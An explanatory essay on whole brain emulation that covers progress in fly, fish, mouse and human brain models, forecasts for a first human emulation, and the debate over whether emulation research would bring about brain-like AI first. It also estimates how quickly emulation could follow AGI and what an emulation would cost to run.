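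Some critics take the long failure to emulate the worm's brain as evidence that emulating larger brains is hopeless. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. This is a fair reply to the claim that emulation is impossible, but it also supports the view that good maps are of limited use without good recordings. In one study, a program trained only on recordings from 284 worms could predict their neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the trend in that study continued, extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

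Larval zebrafish are easier to film because their brains are transparent. Researchers have recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then scanned the same fish's brain and expected to finish its connectome in 2026. The two datasets together would let modellers compare structure and activity across nearly the whole brain of one vertebrate. However, the recordings capture only about one image per second, far too slow to show individual spikes.

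### The fruit fly

The fly is the most advanced case. In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a working model of more than 127,400 of the neurons. The model neurons were leaky buckets of the kind described above, all with the same threshold and time constant. The strength of a connection depended on its number of synapses, and its sign on whether the sending neuron probably excited or inhibited its targets.

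The only number left to set was the effect of a single synapse. The researchers chose it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make the neuron MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the tube through which the fly eats. The researchers then used the model to predict which other neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae.

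They compared some predictions with calcium recordings and others with what real flies did when particular neurons were silent. They also used optogenetics to activate individual groups of neurons in live flies and see whether the predicted behaviour followed, such as extending the proboscis when there was no sugar. Of the 164 predictions they could check, 91 per cent were correct. Without the optogenetic tests, the figure was 84 per cent, according to *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант.

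This is strong evidence that a map can explain much of how simple circuits work. It is much weaker evidence about the fly as a whole, because the tests covered only feeding and grooming, and the researchers had used part of the feeding circuit to set the model's one adjustable number. The model's neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, while a living fly's brain is always active. In the model, neuromodulators have no effect beyond simple excitation or inhibition, and the connections never change.

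In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and ate. The company called it the first brain upload to produce several behaviours. According to Троицкий вариант, Eon took the wiring from FlyWire and the neuron equations from Shiu's earlier model, added existing models of a fly's vision and body, and ran the body in standard physics software. Eon's contribution was to connect these parts in a loop, so that the fly's movements changed what it sensed, which in turn changed what it did next.

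The most doubtful part is the connection between the neurons and the legs. FlyWire's map does not include muscles, so Eon's engineers designed, and partly trained, the step that turns the firing of neurons into forces on the joints. The video therefore doesn't show how much of the walking comes from the fly's brain and how much from the engineers. By mid-October 2026 Eon had published technical notes about the system but no peer-reviewed paper.

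A few weeks after the video, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that realistic movement can be misleading. They built what they called a digital sphinx by connecting the wiring of a roundworm to the body of a virtual fly and training a small network to translate between the two. The fly walked convincingly, even though a real fly has more neurons controlling its legs than the worm has in its entire body. A realistic walk is therefore poor evidence of a working emulation, although this doesn't prove that Eon's fly is equally meaningless, because Eon at least used a fly's brain. Better tests would measure what happens when researchers turn off a particular neuron, or how the fly responds to something the modellers never used in tuning.

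A newer map covers more of what Eon had to leave out. In September 2026 researchers published a complete connectome of a male fly's nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Modellers will still have to find out how the cord's signals move the muscles.

### Mice and people

Nobody has modelled a whole mouse brain in comparable detail. Researchers at the Allen Institute modelled a column of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The model reproduced several features of how real neurons respond to moving stripes. In a later study, researchers found that some of the model's electrical signals didn't match recordings, and they had to adjust its connections. The modellers had estimated the wiring from many experiments because they had no complete map.

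Researchers can also predict a mouse's neural activity without knowing its wiring. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network could predict how individual neurons would respond to new films. It may be very useful for studying vision, but in Zanichelli and colleagues' terms it is closer to simulation than to emulation, because its internal connections are not the mouse's.

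Models like this are often called "digital twins." Stanford's human digital twin project would also produce a simulation if its model only learned to predict people's brain activity.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran the largest human brain model, simulating 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. At the highest firing rate they tried, the model took about two hours to simulate a minute of brain activity. The processors spent much of this time waiting for data from one another. The hardware shortage may be easier to solve than the shortage of biological data, since the model had the right number of neurons but not a real person's connections.

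The researchers estimated the wiring from medical scans that divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each of which would contain nearly two million neurons on average. They could estimate from the scans how strongly two cubes were connected, but not which neurons in one were connected to which neurons in the other, so they had to assign those connections at random. According to the Asimov Press essay, they also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a tenth to a fifth as many as in a real brain.

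The model's activity had a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex with brain scans taken while a person looked at pictures and judged them. But the researchers had adjusted the model to match such scans, and each scan averages the activity of huge numbers of neurons. A model with entirely different connections might match just as well. The simulation shows that computers can handle a network with as many neurons as a human brain, though slowly and with too few synapses, but it is very weak evidence that anyone is close to emulating a person.

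### When a human emulation might arrive

In the Asimov Press essay, Schons gives one of the few recent timelines with a separate date for each stage. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a small brain, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could take ten years longer. The human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the first human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

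His budget of tens of billions of dollars for a complete human emulation is hard to reconcile with his other estimates. Extrapolating from the mouse, he puts the cost of a first human connectome alone at about $100 billion, so mapping would first have to become even cheaper. The schedule also assumes steady funding, which is far from certain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and prepare for a complete mouse map by 2033. Changes in the agency's priorities in early 2025 appear to have affected one of its largest projects, although Zanichelli and colleagues report that the technical work was continuing without its support.

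Schons expects AI to speed up some of the work but doubts it will speed up the whole process as much, because technicians still have to prepare and image physical tissue. His dates do not assume that AGI arrives first and takes over the research.

People also often quote 2064 as the median estimate for the first human emulation. This date probably comes from a later computer model by Sandberg, not from the 2008 roadmap he wrote with Bostrom. The model used the Monte Carlo method, which repeats a forecast many times with randomly chosen assumptions. The median is the date by which half of the runs have produced an emulation. The estimate is only as good as the ranges the modeller chose for things like funding and computing power, and it is not based on a survey of experts.

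These dates are not necessarily for the first emulation of a particular person. Schons expects the first human brain model to combine data from many people, because no single brain will provide enough. Such a model might think in a recognisably human way without having anyone's memories. Copying an individual would require a detailed scan of that person's brain and a reliable way to recover memories and temperament from it. Schons gives no date for this.

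## Whether emulation research leads first to brain-like AI

Much of the knowledge that emulation requires would also be useful to AI developers. If neuroscientists worked out how human synapses change with experience, an AI company could build the same rules into a learning program without scanning a brain. This is why Bostrom worries that a push for emulation would produce brain-like AI first.

The argument that brain-like AI will arrive before a faithful emulation has three premises: emulating a brain requires learning a great deal about how neurons compute, part of that knowledge is enough to build useful AI, and AI companies will use it as soon as they can get it. Bostrom also suspects that brain-like AI is the least safe kind.

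### Harmful until it succeeds

The forum article *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes this argument furthest, claiming that emulation research is harmful by default. It accepts that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, because a faithful emulation would start out with human values and could make itself more intelligent, so it might be able to protect humanity from AGI. But it argues that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad, because AI companies could use the partial results, and that a project that makes any progress at all will most likely end up in that range.

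The author thinks much the same thing has already happened in AI safety. Researchers who wanted to make AI safe had to learn more about how to build it. Some of them published what they learned, which in the author's opinion sped up AI without making it safe. A secret emulation project might avoid this, but it would have to prevent leaks for many years, which the author considers implausible.

The author is not a neuroscientist and admits forming these opinions recently. The article also defines "partial brain emulation" very broadly, including even an accurate long-term model of one neuron. Partial emulations in this sense will almost certainly come before a whole one, but whether they will help anyone build AI depends on which part of the brain researchers have modelled and what an engineer could do with the model.

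### Copying a brain without understanding it

If emulation is like porting a program, as Hanson suggested, a team might copy a brain without learning anything that would help an AI company. Shiu's fly model is some evidence for this. It was built from little more than a wiring map, yet it correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding.

Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* for forty years and still haven't emulated it, which is evidence against the idea that a brain can be emulated without understanding how it works. In the forum article *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody could measure and simulate everything in a brain down to the inside of each cell, so modellers need some idea of what each part is for to decide what to leave out. An engineer simulating a computer chip can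 treat each transistor as a switch and ignore how it responds to heat, but only because she knows that the chip uses it as a switch. A reply to the article, apparently by Byrnes, adds that even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* at normal speed by simulating a chip transistor by transistor.

So emulation does seem to require understanding neurons, but that isn't the same as understanding thought. A team could know the rules for every kind of neuron and synapse, as Hanson's programmer knows the language, and still have no idea how billions of them together produce a mathematical proof. AI researchers are already in a similar position with language models. They can read every number in a model but explain little of what it does.

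Even so, an AI company might need only the rules by which synapses learn. It could build those rules into a large artificial network, train it and see what happened. A project that copied brains without understanding them would still face this problem, because a tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer).

Researchers could try to avoid the danger by leaving out the update rules, but the resulting model would be frozen and might behave like the original for only half a minute or so. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* guesses that an emulation of a person that stayed accurate for one minute would be about as useful as modern language models, which already exist.

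### Whether part of a brain would be enough

People building AI have a great advantage over people building emulations because they can replace whatever they don't understand. Suppose researchers know how the cortex learns but not how the brain decides which memories to keep. An AI company can write its own program for choosing memories, but an emulation team that does the same will no longer have a faithful copy. Byrnes expects that, because of this difference, there may be a substantial period when brain-like AI is possible but emulation is not.

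Emulation teams may be tempted to fill the gaps in the same way, by training the missing parts until the whole model behaves usefully. Some fly modellers have already done something similar. The forum article cites one 2024 model with parameters trained on task performance and another with parameters trained on behaviour. Applied to a human brain, this might produce something that resembles a person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverges as its artificial learning rules take effect. Making such a system competent would be easier than making it human, so an emulation project could become an AI project without anyone deciding that it should.

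How much AI would gain depends heavily on what researchers learn. The reply apparently by Byrnes distinguishes what an animal knows from how it works out something new. A connectome mostly records the result of past learning, much as a trained language model's parameters do, and shows only indirectly how the learning happened. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so a snapshot of someone's cortex would add little, while an algorithm for learning from a single experience might add a great deal. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. An emulation's update rules have to capture the biological mechanism for doing this.

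Mapping the brain would therefore probably do little to advance brain-like AI, while discovering its update rules would help much more. A useful emulation needs both, and researchers currently know far more about mapping.

Starting with animals may not reduce the risk that emulation research leads first to brain-like AI. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests emulating flies, then mice and then small primates, since a mouse emulation would be harmless however long it ran. The author replies that somebody else could take the emulated mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it. There is little evidence for either view, because nobody has emulated a mouse. But if mouse and human cortex learn in roughly the same way, as Byrnes believes, the author is right that a mouse emulation could reveal most of what is needed to build brain-like AI.

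### Whether AI companies would use it

Companies would almost certainly try to turn emulation research into brain-like AI. In June 2026 Flourish, a start-up developing AI models inspired by the human brain, raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The company wants to reduce AI's electricity use and estimates that a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information. According to *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars*, it is also looking for a way to let AI keep learning and is running biological experiments to find what it considers the fundamental algorithm of thought.

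By comparison, a 2026 forum memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates emulation-specific funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Flourish raised well over ten times that in one round. This shows that a useful discovery about learning in the cortex would have a buyer, but not that brain-like AI will work, since investors often fund ideas that fail.

Flourish's funding also weakens the case against emulation research. If the company discovers the brain's learning rules independently, an emulation project that finds them later will reveal little new. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows for this exception and suggests that, in that case, a race to complete an emulation might be worth trying.

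The commenter who suggested starting with animals also objects that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are making rapid progress anyway. The author has a good answer. People who want emulations to rescue humanity from AI assume that a human brain can do something important that AI still can't. If so, anyone who puts this ability into a computer has created something AI companies would want. But this answer works only while the brain has such an advantage, which becomes less certain with every year of progress in designed AI.

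An older forum thread, *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, argues that emulations would quickly turn into brain-like AI even if they came first. An emulated worker's owner could make any neuron fire at any time, change what the worker finds pleasant and remove whatever the job doesn't need. The owner would also prefer workers without personhood, to whom he would owe nothing. Soon hardly any of the workers would be copies of people, so the kind of emulation economy Hanson imagined would not last.

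This assumes that minds are easy to improve. According to the thread, people often keep most of their abilities after a small stroke, so an emulation could probably survive the removal of some parts. But that doesn't show that an emulation could be made better at law or engineering, and by the thread's own account there is no precedent for adding brain matter to an existing brain. A better reason to expect improvement is that experiments on emulations would be cheap. The Boss could try thousands of changes on copies and keep the best, if the law allowed it.

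### What neuroscience has given AI so far

Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. The 2026 memo classifies twenty major innovations in deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks that underlies modern AI. Neuroscience was a direct cause of only two: the original idea of a neural network, from 1958, and the convolutional networks that made image recognition practical, from 1989. Five others are weakly linked to the brain. The remaining thirteen have no link to it. They include backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

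Ideas have also often gone from AI to neuroscience. In 1988, Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from changes in its own predictions. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz reported that dopamine neurons appear to do something similar. Even convolutional networks reuse the same connection strengths at many places in an image, which real neurons are not known to do.

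The memo uses this record to estimate how much a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up AI. Let $a$ be the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, $S$ the amount the world spends each year on the relevant parts of neuroscience, $I$ the investment and $T$ the number of years until AGI. Over that time neuroscience contributes $aT$ years of AI progress, and the investment pays for $I/(ST)$ of the neuroscience. The expected acceleration is

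$$aT \times \frac{I}{ST} = \frac{aI}{S} \text{ years,}$$

so the length of the wait cancels out. The memo's central figures are 3 per cent for $a$ and 7 per cent for $I/S$, which give

$$0.03 \times 0.07 = 0.0021 \text{ years} \approx 0.8 \text{ days.}$$

Its low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

The memo's author worked out these rough figures with the help of a chatbot. The 3 per cent is a judgement based partly on the historical record and partly on how little the world spends on neuroscience compared with AI, though the author thinks zero is the single most likely value. The 7 per cent assumes relevant spending of $1–2 billion a year, but elsewhere the memo gives $2–4 billion for much the same category, which would roughly halve the result.

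More importantly, the calculation also treats an emulation project as an average piece of neuroscience. The memo does consider a sudden breakthrough. A 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years would raise $a$ to 10 per cent, which the author calls generous. But that chance applies to neuroscience as a whole. If a $100 million project on update rules had a 1 per cent chance of making such a discovery, it would be expected to bring AI forward by about 18 days.

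*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that little has passed from neuroscience to AI, and explains this by saying that there hasn't yet been much worth taking. This makes the two estimates easier to reconcile, because today's research could have a small effect even if research that nearly succeeds would have a large one. The memo is about spending $100 million now, which probably wouldn't get anyone close to an emulation, while the forum article is about a project that does get close. Schons expects a human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, and for $20 billion the memo's formula gives about five months. That number isn't very reliable either, since the formula isn't designed for sums many times larger than the field's whole budget.

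### Whether brain-like AI is the least safe kind

Bostrom thinks brain-like AI compares poorly with the alternatives. A faithful emulation would have human motives and behave in familiar ways. An AI designed from first principles would at least have builders who understood it. Brain-like AI might have neither advantage, because engineers could assemble it from copied pieces they didn't fully understand and leave out whatever makes people care about one another.

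The comparison with designed AI was more convincing in 2014 than it is now. Companies build AI by training enormous networks, not by working from a clear theory of intelligence, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it became much worse at monitoring its flagship model. If brain-like AI replaced a system like that, its builders might understand the new system at least as well as the old one.

The risk also depends on which parts of the brain researchers copy. *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* (2025), a Future of Life Institute interview with Byrnes, covers his distinction between AGI that people control and AGI with social instincts. A program that learned as well as the human cortex but pursued whatever reward a company chose for it would be as ingenious as a person but have no conscience. A program with something like human compassion might be safer than current AI, though people with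 ordinary instincts have often abused power. Bostrom's ranking therefore seems right only for brain-like AI without human motives.

### Mapping the brain's motives first

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes argues that researchers should aim for the safer version of brain-like AI by mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem first and working out the cortex later, ideally much later. On his theory, the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum mainly run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do other things, including producing the innate drives that make people hungry, lonely or kind. If researchers work out the cortex first, engineers will know how to build a powerful learner before anyone knows how to make it care about people.

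According to Byrnes, nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the parts of the brain that learn. They want to know how the brain uses a reward signal, whereas he wants to know how it calculates the reward. AI developers have little commercial reason to study that question, because a program can be highly capable with almost any goal.

This is also why he supports connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring, even though he largely agrees that a project to build a whole emulation would be harmful. He thinks a new map would reveal little about how the cortex learns, because thousands of studies have already described its circuits. It would reveal much more about the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain many small circuits with different jobs. According to the reply under the forum article, there are a few thousand relevant groups of neurons, and researchers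 carefully describe about ten a year, so the work would take centuries at that rate. A map wouldn't replace these studies but could show which groups to study first.

Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. The pieces of mammalian brain mapped so far are mostly cortex and leave out the deeper structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Developers now train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which shapes outward behaviour. Marblestone and Payne hope that mapping the missing circuits would suggest better goals to train AI on.

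Interest in this idea goes beyond connectomics. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, proposes several ways neuroscience might help, such as training AI on brain recordings and identifying the objectives the brain learns from. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, included Payne's talk *Connectomics & AI Safety* in its 2024 workshop on emulation. So far these are mainly plans. The 2025 network that predicted mouse neurons' responses to films makes impressive use of brain data, but it models the visual cortex, which has little to do with kindness.

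A map of the hypothalamus may also be less useful than Byrnes hopes. Many neurons there communicate through neuropeptides, which can act on cells they have no synapse with, and similar signals are one reason the worm's wiring predicts its activity so poorly. Byrnes acknowledges that researchers would need further experiments, and he would like maps that also show which neurons make and detect these chemicals. Researchers could test the approach inexpensively in flies. If they still can't work out what a fly finds rewarding when they have a complete map, they are unlikely to work out how compassion arises from a map of the human hypothalamus.

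*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects instead that studying rewards, though probably safe, is unlikely to solve the problem, partly because it avoids the question of how intelligence works. It argues that someone has to know whether an AI will keep its good intentions as it learns and changes itself. A reply, apparently by Byrnes, is that parents don't demand such a guarantee from their children, and that a good disposition may be the most anyone can give a successor. The author answers that children are human and so mostly share human values already. This seems right, so the comparison with children is reassuring only if the copied drives are very close to the human ones.

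Timing is another difficulty. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for complete human connectomes in the 2030s. The later reply suggests a date of about 2040 for a basic connectome, or 2050 or later if funding is short. Byrnes also expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, which would leave time for brain research to matter. Their progress since then makes that assumption riskier.

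An early map might still shorten the gap between brain-like AI and emulation. Suppose scientists learn how the brain computes in 2045 and mapping a human brain takes ten years. If they start mapping only then, brain-like AI could have a ten-year lead. If the map already exists, Byrnes thinks the two could arrive at nearly the same time, and with secrecy and luck, emulations might even be the only AGI for a few years. He also gives several reasons why it might go less well. The map might lack something essential, for example, or a mind adapted to one particular body might cope badly without it. The version of the brain's algorithms that runs best on a chip might also differ so much from the original that nobody could transfer a person's memories to it without loss.

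## Whether advanced AI brings brain emulation, and at what cost

AI may help emulation much more than emulation research has helped AI. Programs already trace most of the wiring in new brain maps, and an AGI could take over much of the analysis and design that scientists now do. Emulation might then follow AGI within a few years. But that will only happen if somebody still wants to build an emulation by then, and emulations look very expensive to run.

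### Automated tracing

Experts working on a cubic millimetre of human brain needed 3.5 hours to correct a neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. With PATHFINDER, it would still take about 3.6 billion hours, or 180,000 people working full-time for ten years. For 1,000 people to finish in ten years, the software would have to cut the work by another factor of 180.

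The 3.5-hour figure is probably too low. Many neurons have fibres that extend beyond a sample one millimetre wide, so the experts were often correcting only part of a cell. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons writes that a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, proofreading the neurons in a human brain would take 3.4 trillion hours, and PATHFINDER would still leave about 41 billion hours of work.

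Mapping even a fly's nervous system takes a lot of human work after software has produced the first draft. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* reports that 29 experts corrected the new map of a male fly over three years. This took an estimated 44 person-years, or about 32 minutes for each of the fly's 166,700 neurons. FlyWire's earlier map of a female fly's brain took about 33 person-years, or 28 minutes per neuron. The labour per neuron didn't fall between the two maps, though the male map also covers the nerve cord and the two teams may have checked their work to different standards.

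Newer tools should reduce this labour. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a program on corrections people had already made to the male fly map, and found that it could provide 90 per cent of the value of one proofreading procedure for 20 per cent of the cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years, but this made the map's connections only 1.3 percentage points more complete. *Probe-EM* (2026) describes a tracing method that needs no extra training and cuts manual proofreading time by a third.

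People still have to check the results. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025), which presents another error-correcting program, notes that large maps still need proofreading after automatic tracing. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports that PATHFINDER has become faster and more accurate since its developers added artificial neurons to its training data, but verifying a map of a fly's brain still takes years of human effort.

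This probably won't remain true for long. Tracing is entirely digital, and every finished map gives AI developers more checked examples to train on. Schons reports that many experts expect to solve proofreading soon. The 2026 forum memo on emulation and the AI transition assumes that the problem will disappear once AGI exists.

### The work that stays physical

An AGI could also design experiments, write simulation software and look for ways to infer what a neuron does from its shape and chemistry. *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (Foresight Institute, 2023) describes a similar proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple for a world in which AGI was ten years away. He suggested that AI could set a model's parameters from images of dead tissue, and that researchers could check the results against slices of human brain and small pieces of brain tissue grown in the laboratory.

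Better ideas do much less to speed up the handling of tissue. People or robots must fix a brain, cut it into about 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks, then expand, stain and image each block. By the memo's estimate, the chemistry alone would take at least several weeks. Imaging goes faster with more microscopes, but a one-year scan would need about 16,000 of them and a three-month scan about 64,000. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind a year, so making 64,000 would take more than a century at the current rate. The microscope counts also assume microscopes 56 times faster than those Tavakoli and colleagues used. Microscopes that fast exist, but their images are not yet sharp enough for tracing.

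Finding the update rules may take longer. One approach is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, then preserve them and examine what has changed. The neurons need one to three months to mature. Biologists might find ways to shorten this, but an AGI couldn't eliminate the wait by reasoning alone. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to find the rules. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

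Molecular simulations could replace some of these experiments. A simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but it lets researchers follow every molecule from start to finish instead of seeing the neuron at a single moment. AI could make the simulations much cheaper by finding better algorithms. Researchers would still need experiments to check the simulations.

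They would also have to practise on mice, because scanning destroys the brain. A team that later discovers it failed to label an important protein can't scan the same person again. Some of these tests are slow no matter how intelligent the team is. For example, testing whether an emulated mouse remembers a maze after a year as well as a real mouse would requires keeping a real mouse for a year.

### How long emulation would take after AGI

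The memo's author thinks that if AGI arrived tomorrow, the first human emulation would take about six months at best and could easily take more than a year. Finishing in six months would require about $10 billion of equipment, simulations that mostly work, and success at every step on the first attempt.

The main steps have to happen roughly in order. Researchers need some working update rules before they can learn much from tests on mice, and they need successful tests on mice before they risk a human brain. If growing neurons takes one month, a single round of mouse tests takes two and the scan takes three, the total is six months. If growing neurons takes three months, the mouse tests take three two-month rounds and the scan takes a year, the total is 21 months. Neither total includes time to build the microscopes.

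The author wrote the memo with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, and says that the model wrote most of the appendices, which contain many of the calculations. Several of the memo's important inputs match the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. For example, they also conclude that simulations of mammal brains are limited mainly by memory and the connections between chips, and no longer by raw processing power. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the author took many of the inputs from that report.

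The appendices also contain at least two mistakes. They give the width of a one-millimetre block after 16-fold expansion as 16 centimetres, when it would be 1.6, so the laboratory would be handling about 27 litres of gel at a time, not the 25 to 30 cubic metres in the memo. They also allow only 6.5 hours to image each block. Tavakoli and colleagues needed that long for a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and a whole block would take nearly five days even with the faster microscopes. The estimate of 16,000 microscopes uses the correct speed, so neither mistake affects the timetable.

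How much of the work an AGI could hurry matters more. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is about 22 years away. To reduce 22 years to one, AI would have to eliminate about 95 per cent of the time. If it made 80 per cent of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the project would still take

$$0.2 \times 22 = 4.4 \text{ years.}$$

The process has dozens of interdependent steps and, as Schons points out, relies on practical skills that people learn over years of lab work. But much of his 22-year timeline is probably spent raising money and finishing smaller brains first, and a rich company with an AGI could speed up both. One to five years after AGI therefore seems a better guess than six months.

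One schedule for uploading a human brain has already failed, or is at least failing. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed doing it within five years. He thought a team could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million. He was relying partly on transformers to learn the structure of the brain as they had learned the structure of language. Language models have improved enormously since then, but nobody is close to scanning a whole human brain in that much detail.

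### Which is likely to come first

The likely order of AGI and emulation depends on when AGI arrives, and forecasts of that still differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, collects forecasts made by several methods. Language models wrote most of the first draft of this study too, although people directed, checked and revised it. The table compares these forecasts with Schons's dates for emulation.

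| Source of forecast | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Some forecasters, including leaders of AI companies | AGI | about 2027 to 2030 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | AGI | 2030s |
| Large survey of AI researchers, 2023 | machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) |
| Schons, if all goes well | a human emulation | late 2040s |
| Schons, with long delays | a human emulation | as late as the 2090s |

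The survey date is less reliable than it looks. A survey one year before gave a median date 13 years later, and small changes in the wording of the question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. The median answer to a question about the full automation of labour was 2116. The survey also predates the AI systems of the past three years, which have led Brockman to conclude that AGI is already here. A weakness of the earliest forecasts is that several come from people whose companies benefit when investors expect AGI soon.

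Even so, hardly any combination of these dates puts emulation clearly first. The two would arrive at about the same time only if AGI came at the survey's median date or later and emulation came about when Schons hopes. A copy of a particular person would probably come after that. On any of the faster forecasts, AGI arrives at least ten years before emulation.

AI's help would shorten AGI's lead over emulation, but AGI would still come first. Suppose the first emulation takes three years after AGI. If AGI arrives in 2032, emulation arrives in 2035 rather than the late 2040s. If AGI arrives in 2037, emulation arrives in 2040. Each year gained or lost on AGI moves emulation by about a year. Emulation would come first only if AGI were delayed until people could build an emulation without its help, which would mean a delay of at least 20 years on Schons's estimate.

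### What an emulation would cost to run

Once someone has built an emulation, it has to run on something. The memo measures this in H100s, graphics processors made by Nvidia that AI companies use in large numbers. It starts from a model in Zanichelli and colleagues' data that divides each neuron into five compartments. Running the model at human speed would take 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, and an H100 can do about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> of the kind required:

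$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{19}}{6.7 \times 10^{13}} \approx 209{,}000 \text{ chips.}$$

Nearly all of this effort goes on updating 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, although most neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal reached it. This would reduce the arithmetic so much that the main problem would be storing the state of all the synapses. With some allowance for learning, the memo's central estimate is about 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes), which needs roughly 20,000 H100s. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, the emulation would cost

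$$20{,}000 \times \$2 = \$40{,}000 \text{ an hour.}$$

A skilled office worker costs about $200 an hour. An emulation running at human speed would cost about $40,000 an hour, 200 times as much for the same amount of thinking. If it ran five times faster for the same hourly cost, each hour of thought would cost $8,000, still 40 times as much as the worker's.

The $40,000 figure assumes that programmers can delete a large share of the weakest synapses without harming the person. Nobody has tested this in a realistic brain model, and without the deletions the cost rises to about $80,000 an hour. Schons also estimates that a human brain would need 20,000 processors, but he assumes the simplest possible neurons. A detailed emulation could easily cost more than either estimate.

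Speed is limited because the model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish one step before any can begin the next. With 20,000 chips, the calculations for the neurons alone take about 11 millionths of a second per step. At five times human speed, each step can last 20 millionths of a second, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, each step can last only 10 millionths of a second, which is too short for the calculations. Adding chips would help up to a point but would make each emulation more expensive. Beyond about 100 times human speed, a step would end before a message could cross the network and return.

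Hardware like this therefore could not run emulations as fast as Hanson's uploads, which ran about 260 times faster than biological people. In a day, the emulated software engineer would do five days of work, rather than the eight months possible at Hanson's speed. Five times human speed would still be a great advance. It is 600 times faster than the Fudan simulation, which ran at 1/120 of human speed with simpler neurons and is the fastest so far with as many neurons as a human brain.

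An AI company would do better to run AI models on the chips. If one copy of a leading model needs 8 to 16 H100s, the same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. Future models may be much larger, but even if each copy needed 100 chips, the company could run 200 AI workers for every emulated one.

### Whether a mind needs so much computing

The cost would be very different if most of the detail in the model turned out to be unnecessary. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second might be enough to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. An emulation that needed no more than this would require

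$$\frac{10^{15}}{6.7 \times 10^{13}} \approx 15 \text{ chips,}$$

which would cost about $30 an hour. At that price, an emulated engineer would be much cheaper than a living one.

The difficulty is memory. Fifteen H100s hold about 1.2 terabytes in total, or one bit for every 18 synapses in a human brain. Storing one byte per synapse would take about 2,100 chips and cost about $4,250 an hour, and one byte is hardly enough to record a synapse's strength, let alone which neurons it joins. The $30 emulation is therefore possible only if most of the wiring can be discarded or greatly compressed. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't show that it can, because he was asking what a computer would need to think as well as a person, which it could do without copying anyone's brain.

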